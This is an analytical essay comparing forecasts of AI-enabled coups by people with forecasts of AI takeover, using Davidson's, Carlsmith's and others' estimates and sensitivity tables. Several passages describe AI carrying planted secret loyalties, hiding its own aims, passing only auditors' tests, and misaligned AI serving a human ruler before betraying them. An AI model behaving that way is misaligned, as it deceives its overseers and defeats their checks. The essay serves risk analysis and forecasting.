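In the August 2025 AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He gave roughly the same figure for AI takeover.

His explanation is more useful than the number. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligence, that either the government or the companies' chief executives would control it, and that some executives would use it to gain a bit more influence. He was less sure that an executive would plant a secret loyalty, since that might seem too egregious, or new checks might have made it hard by then. He also doubted that the plan would work, because the loyalty would have to spread into military systems and the AI would have to be free of hidden aims of its own.

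Davidson suggested 40% for each of two such doubtful steps. Their product is 16%, so a total of 10% implies a combined probability of about 63% for the steps he considered fairly likely. At the end of his answer he wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch and perhaps he should add the two probabilities, but he didn't settle on a new figure.

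Davidson discussed the same risk a month earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of that interview, gives his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years. At a constant annual risk, that would grow to about 23% by 2100, the same figure that nonplus reached. The match is an accident, because the risk would probably be concentrated in the years when AI overtakes people, and Davidson's 10% isn't conditional on anyone solving alignment.

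A figure for the United States also doesn't measure the risk worldwide. Davidson told AXRP that already autocratic countries such as China and Russia were at very large risk, because their leaders have completed half or more of the steps. The chance of an AI-enabled power grab somewhere in the world must be higher than his 10% for the United States, perhaps much higher, but a dictator who consolidated power in a weak country would have far less influence on the long-term future than one who seized power in the United States.

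### Estimates of AI takeover

Estimates for AI takeover are far more numerous and vary more widely. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk of "more than 50%". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

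| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | This century, if superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved | 23% |
| Davidson, to AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | 10% |
| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup | 30 years | 10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | People misuse AI that obeys them | None given | 8% |
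| Davidson, to AXRP | AI takeover | None given | About 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | By 2070 | 5% in 2021, over 10% in 2022 |
| Greenblatt, in Transformer | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | If the world tries hard to prevent it | 7% |

Hardly any two rows measure the same thing. Davidson's two estimates from the AXRP interview are the best available comparison, since he gave both in the same answer. However, he didn't specify a time period for either, and he described them as roughly similar.

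### Why 23% is not four times Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's 5% already accounts for the possibility that nobody builds powerful enough AI or that the AI turns out to be safe. The 23% applies only to futures with superintelligence and solved alignment, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of reaching such a future before the two can be compared.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 70% chance that people solve alignment if it does. Then:

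0.8 × 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.129

That is about 13%. Both inputs are only illustrations, and the answer depends heavily on them. Someone who assigned 50% to superintelligence and 30% to alignment would get 3%, while someone who assigned 95% and 90% would get 20%. The two could agree with everything nonplus wrote about presidents and companies and still differ almost sixfold on the overall risk.

The 13% leaves out futures in which a small group takes over with AI that is less than superintelligent or only roughly aligned. It also doesn't measure how bad the result would be, whereas Carlsmith's figure is for an existential catastrophe. If half of the futures controlled by fewer than 25 people were existential catastrophes, counting only those would lower the 13% to about 6%.

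That looks close to Carlsmith's original 5%, but the result ranges from under 1% to almost 19% if the share of these futures that are catastrophic varies from 20% to 95% and the chances of superintelligence and alignment vary as above. Carlsmith's estimate also has a different deadline, 2070.

The conversion doesn't work in the other direction either. If alignment is solved, misaligned AI has almost no chance of taking over, so Carlsmith's estimate would be close to zero under nonplus's assumptions. Because the two estimates cover different futures, a forecaster can add the 13% to an estimate of AI takeover without double-counting.

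### What it means for a premise to carry weight

In a product, equal proportional changes have equal effects. Halving the probability of the capability premise halves the total, and so does halving the probability of the attempt premise, even if one starts at 90% and the other at 40%. (Equal changes in percentage points are another matter. Ten extra points increase a premise at 20% by half, but a premise at 80% by only an eighth.)

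All the premises therefore count equally in the arithmetic. A premise carries weight when credible estimates of it are far apart, because choosing a different estimate then changes the conclusion a great deal. The right measure of this spread is the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

The table applies this to the five premises about human power grabs, using illustrative ranges. The central values for attempt and success are 40% each, like Davidson's two doubtful steps, though his second step also covers part of the control premise. Multiplying these by the values for capability and control gives about a 10% chance of a successful power grab. Multiplying that by a 40% chance of lasting harm gives a 4% chance of existential catastrophe.

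| Premise | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low | Chance of catastrophe as this premise alone varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70% | 90% | 95% | 1.4 | 3.1% to 4.3% |
| Control | 30% | 70% | 90% | 3 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Attempt | 10% | 40% | 80% | 8 | 1.0% to 8.1% |
| Success | 10% | 40% | 70% | 7 | 1.0% to 7.1% |
| Lasting harm | 10% | 40% | 90% | 9 | 1.0% to 9.1% |

The total is 0.02% with every premise at its low value and 43% with every premise at its high value. Few people would hold either view, but the gap shows that the argument's form alone does little to narrow the estimate.

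Capability matters least here because its probability range is narrow. The range would have been much wider five years ago, but AI has since advanced so much that a low probability by 2100 is hard to justify, although robots still lag behind software. A forecast for only the next five years would need a much wider range, and capability could then matter as much as any other premise.

The range for the attempt premise is wide because the historical record is a poor match for the likely plotters. No dataset can measure how often people would try to seize power if they commanded an army that couldn't refuse orders.

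Estimates of success differ mainly because forecasters assume different levels of automation. Two forecasters could agree entirely about how strong South Korea's institutions are, but one who imagines the hesitant soldiers outside its parliament in 2024 will give a much lower probability than one who imagines obedient machines in their place.

Much of the disagreement about lasting harm is over values, so evidence may never narrow it. In Forethought's model of moral diversity, 25 randomly chosen people would achieve only about 0.25% of the future's possible value if one person in 10,000 were a bodhisattva. Anyone who accepts that model should regard almost any regime that follows a power grab as a catastrophe if it lasts, while someone who rejects it might think a regime run by reasonably kind people has a good chance of avoiding catastrophe.

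### When one premise moves another

The table changes one premise at a time, which probably understates the importance of the success premise, because would-be plotters consider their chances before they act. If better safeguards cut the chance of success from 40% to 10%, and this deterred half of the people who would have tried, the total probability would fall from 4% to 0.5% instead of 1%. Those who still tried would tend to be desperate or overconfident, so their attempts might also be clumsier.

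Which premise matters most also depends on the plotter. For a company leader acting alone, it is probably the premise that the attempt would succeed, because the government can step in. For a head of government, the important questions are whether the law allows anyone to make the machines loyal to one person, and whether the leader would use that loyalty.

A premise can also deserve attention because people can change it. The control premise has a fairly narrow range in the table, but armies and legislatures can act on it directly. If they divided command over military AI and so cut the control premise's probability from 70% to 35%, the chance of catastrophe would halve to 2%, and nobody would first have to work out how ambitious future presidents will be. In Transformer, Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI takeover, calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

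### The premises that matter most for AI takeover

The widest disagreement over Carlsmith's argument is about alignment. He gave 40% to his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Changing this to 95%, as someone who agrees with Bensinger and colleagues might, raises his 2021 total from 5% to 12%, while changing it to 10% lowers the total to 1.3%. People who give that premise a higher probability usually also think it more likely that AI systems will seek power and that no one could stop them, so people's totals differ by much more than this.

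Carlsmith's final premise is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be a disaster. It has little effect on the overall probability, since most people who accept that the loss has happened also accept that it is a disaster. In arguments about human power grabs, the final premise is one of the most disputed.

More technical research could therefore do a lot to settle the argument about AI takeover. It would do less to settle the one about human power grabs, because experiments on a model can test whether a secret loyalty survives an audit but not whether a chief executive would plant one.

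### How alignment links the two risks

Solving alignment removes most of the risk of AI takeover, but it also creates the conditions under which the 23% applies. The next table shows how the two effects offset each other. It keeps the 80% chance of superintelligence and nonplus's 23%, and gives totals assuming either a 30% or an 80% chance that AI takes over if alignment isn't solved.

| Chance of solving alignment | A tiny group controls the future | That or AI takeover, on the 30% view | That or AI takeover, on the 80% view |
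|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 22% | 50% |
| 70% | 13% | 20% | 32% |
| 90% | 17% | 19% | 23% |

If unsolved alignment leads to AI takeover 80% of the time, raising the chance of solving alignment from 30% to 90% cuts the combined risk of AI takeover and human power grabs by more than half. If it leads to takeover 30% of the time, the same improvement cuts the combined risk by only about three percentage points, because a higher risk of human power grabs offsets most of the drop in AI takeover risk. If the figure were less than 23%, solving alignment would raise the combined risk.

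Alignment is still worth solving, since the outcomes may not be equally bad and people can reduce the 23% by other means. Progress on either problem makes progress on the other more valuable. Each percentage point taken off the 23% is worth three times as much when alignment has a 90% chance of success as when it has a 30% chance.

But plotters act on what they believe, and they may be wrong about whether AI is aligned. Davidson told AXRP that alignment research raises the risk of a coup mainly to the extent that everyone learns it has succeeded. False confidence in alignment raises the risks of both a coup and an AI takeover, because it encourages plotters to attempt a coup that hands power to an AI with its own aims.

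Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, hoped that fear of misaligned AI would restrain company leaders. An AI that can hide a loyalty to its maker can presumably also hide aims of its own. A chief executive who was 95% sure the AI had no hidden aims would still face a 5% chance of causing an AI takeover, and would be risking a very comfortable life.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outside auditors and might have trained the AI to pass only the auditors' tests. The AI's success at fooling the auditors would then be weak evidence that it could fool the company. He also expected companies to deploy their AI very widely anyway, so an executive who had already accepted a 5% risk to sell the product would not necessarily increase that risk by adding a secret loyalty.

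But Davidson conceded part of the point. A plotter would want to get their AI into the army before a rival company did, so an executive already worried about misalignment would have a reason to hold back. This deterrent works best on people who take AI takeover seriously, and they may not be the ones most likely to attempt a coup.

Other connections make the two risks rise together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said secret loyalties were, on technical grounds, "strictly more plausible" than scheming AI. If so, evidence that AI can scheme undetected is also evidence that someone could plant a loyalty undetected, and a forecaster should raise both estimates. News that alignment is going well, by contrast, should lower the estimate for AI takeover and may raise the one for human power grabs.

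### Whether a coup would make AI takeover less likely

Davidson argued that preventing coups would be worth the effort even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on it. A reader of Forethought's 2025 report on coups replied that, under this assumption, a coup might be beneficial, because a successful plotter could end the race that makes AI dangerous. If AI takeover destroys all the future's value and human takeover destroys a tenth of it, a coup that rules out AI takeover reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise exceed 10%.

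The reply accepted that AI takeover would look less likely after a coup, but partly because the coup would be evidence about alignment. If AI systems seized a country and then handed it to the person who had given the order, alignment was probably already going well, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

That distinction can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30% overall, but only 5% in futures where a plotter's AI obeys. The coup then sacrifices 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. The 30% figure is the wrong one because it includes the futures in which the plotter's AI would have kept power for itself.

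Another participant doubted that obedience after a coup would be such good evidence of alignment. Misaligned AI that had used a human leader to take one country might still find that leader useful while it gathered more power. How much the leader learns from staying in power therefore depends on how patient such an AI would be. Suppose there was a 70% chance beforehand that the AI was aligned. If misaligned AI had a 90% chance of betraying the leader at once, a leader who is still in charge can be 96% confident that the AI is aligned. With a 30% chance of immediate betrayal, that confidence falls to 77%.

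The participants also disagreed about the race between countries. One side thought that AI able to overthrow its country's government would probably soon be strong enough to end that race, at least if the country had a large lead. In a close race the AI would not be strong enough, and the new ruler would have the same reasons as before to cut corners on safety.

A plotter would also struggle to keep AI under control during the coup. Most people would oppose the plan, so the plotter couldn't easily ask them to help oversee the AI and would have to trust it just when it was gaining the most power. The attempt could therefore increase the chance of AI takeover, even if a coup that left the plotter securely in charge would suggest that the danger had been smaller than people feared.

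The tenth is doubtful too. Davidson has argued that human takeover could be worse than AI takeover, and if it is even equally bad, the case for welcoming a coup fails. But the reader's objection matters for choosing safeguards, since a measure that prevented coups by making AI takeover more likely could do more harm than good. Davidson told AXRP that most measures help against both, such as monitoring large uses of computing power, which could reveal either a plotter's secret project or an AI acting on its own. He named one exception, merging all AI development into one project. He thought a very carefully designed merger could reduce the risk of a coup below today's level, but that several well-regulated projects would reduce it further.
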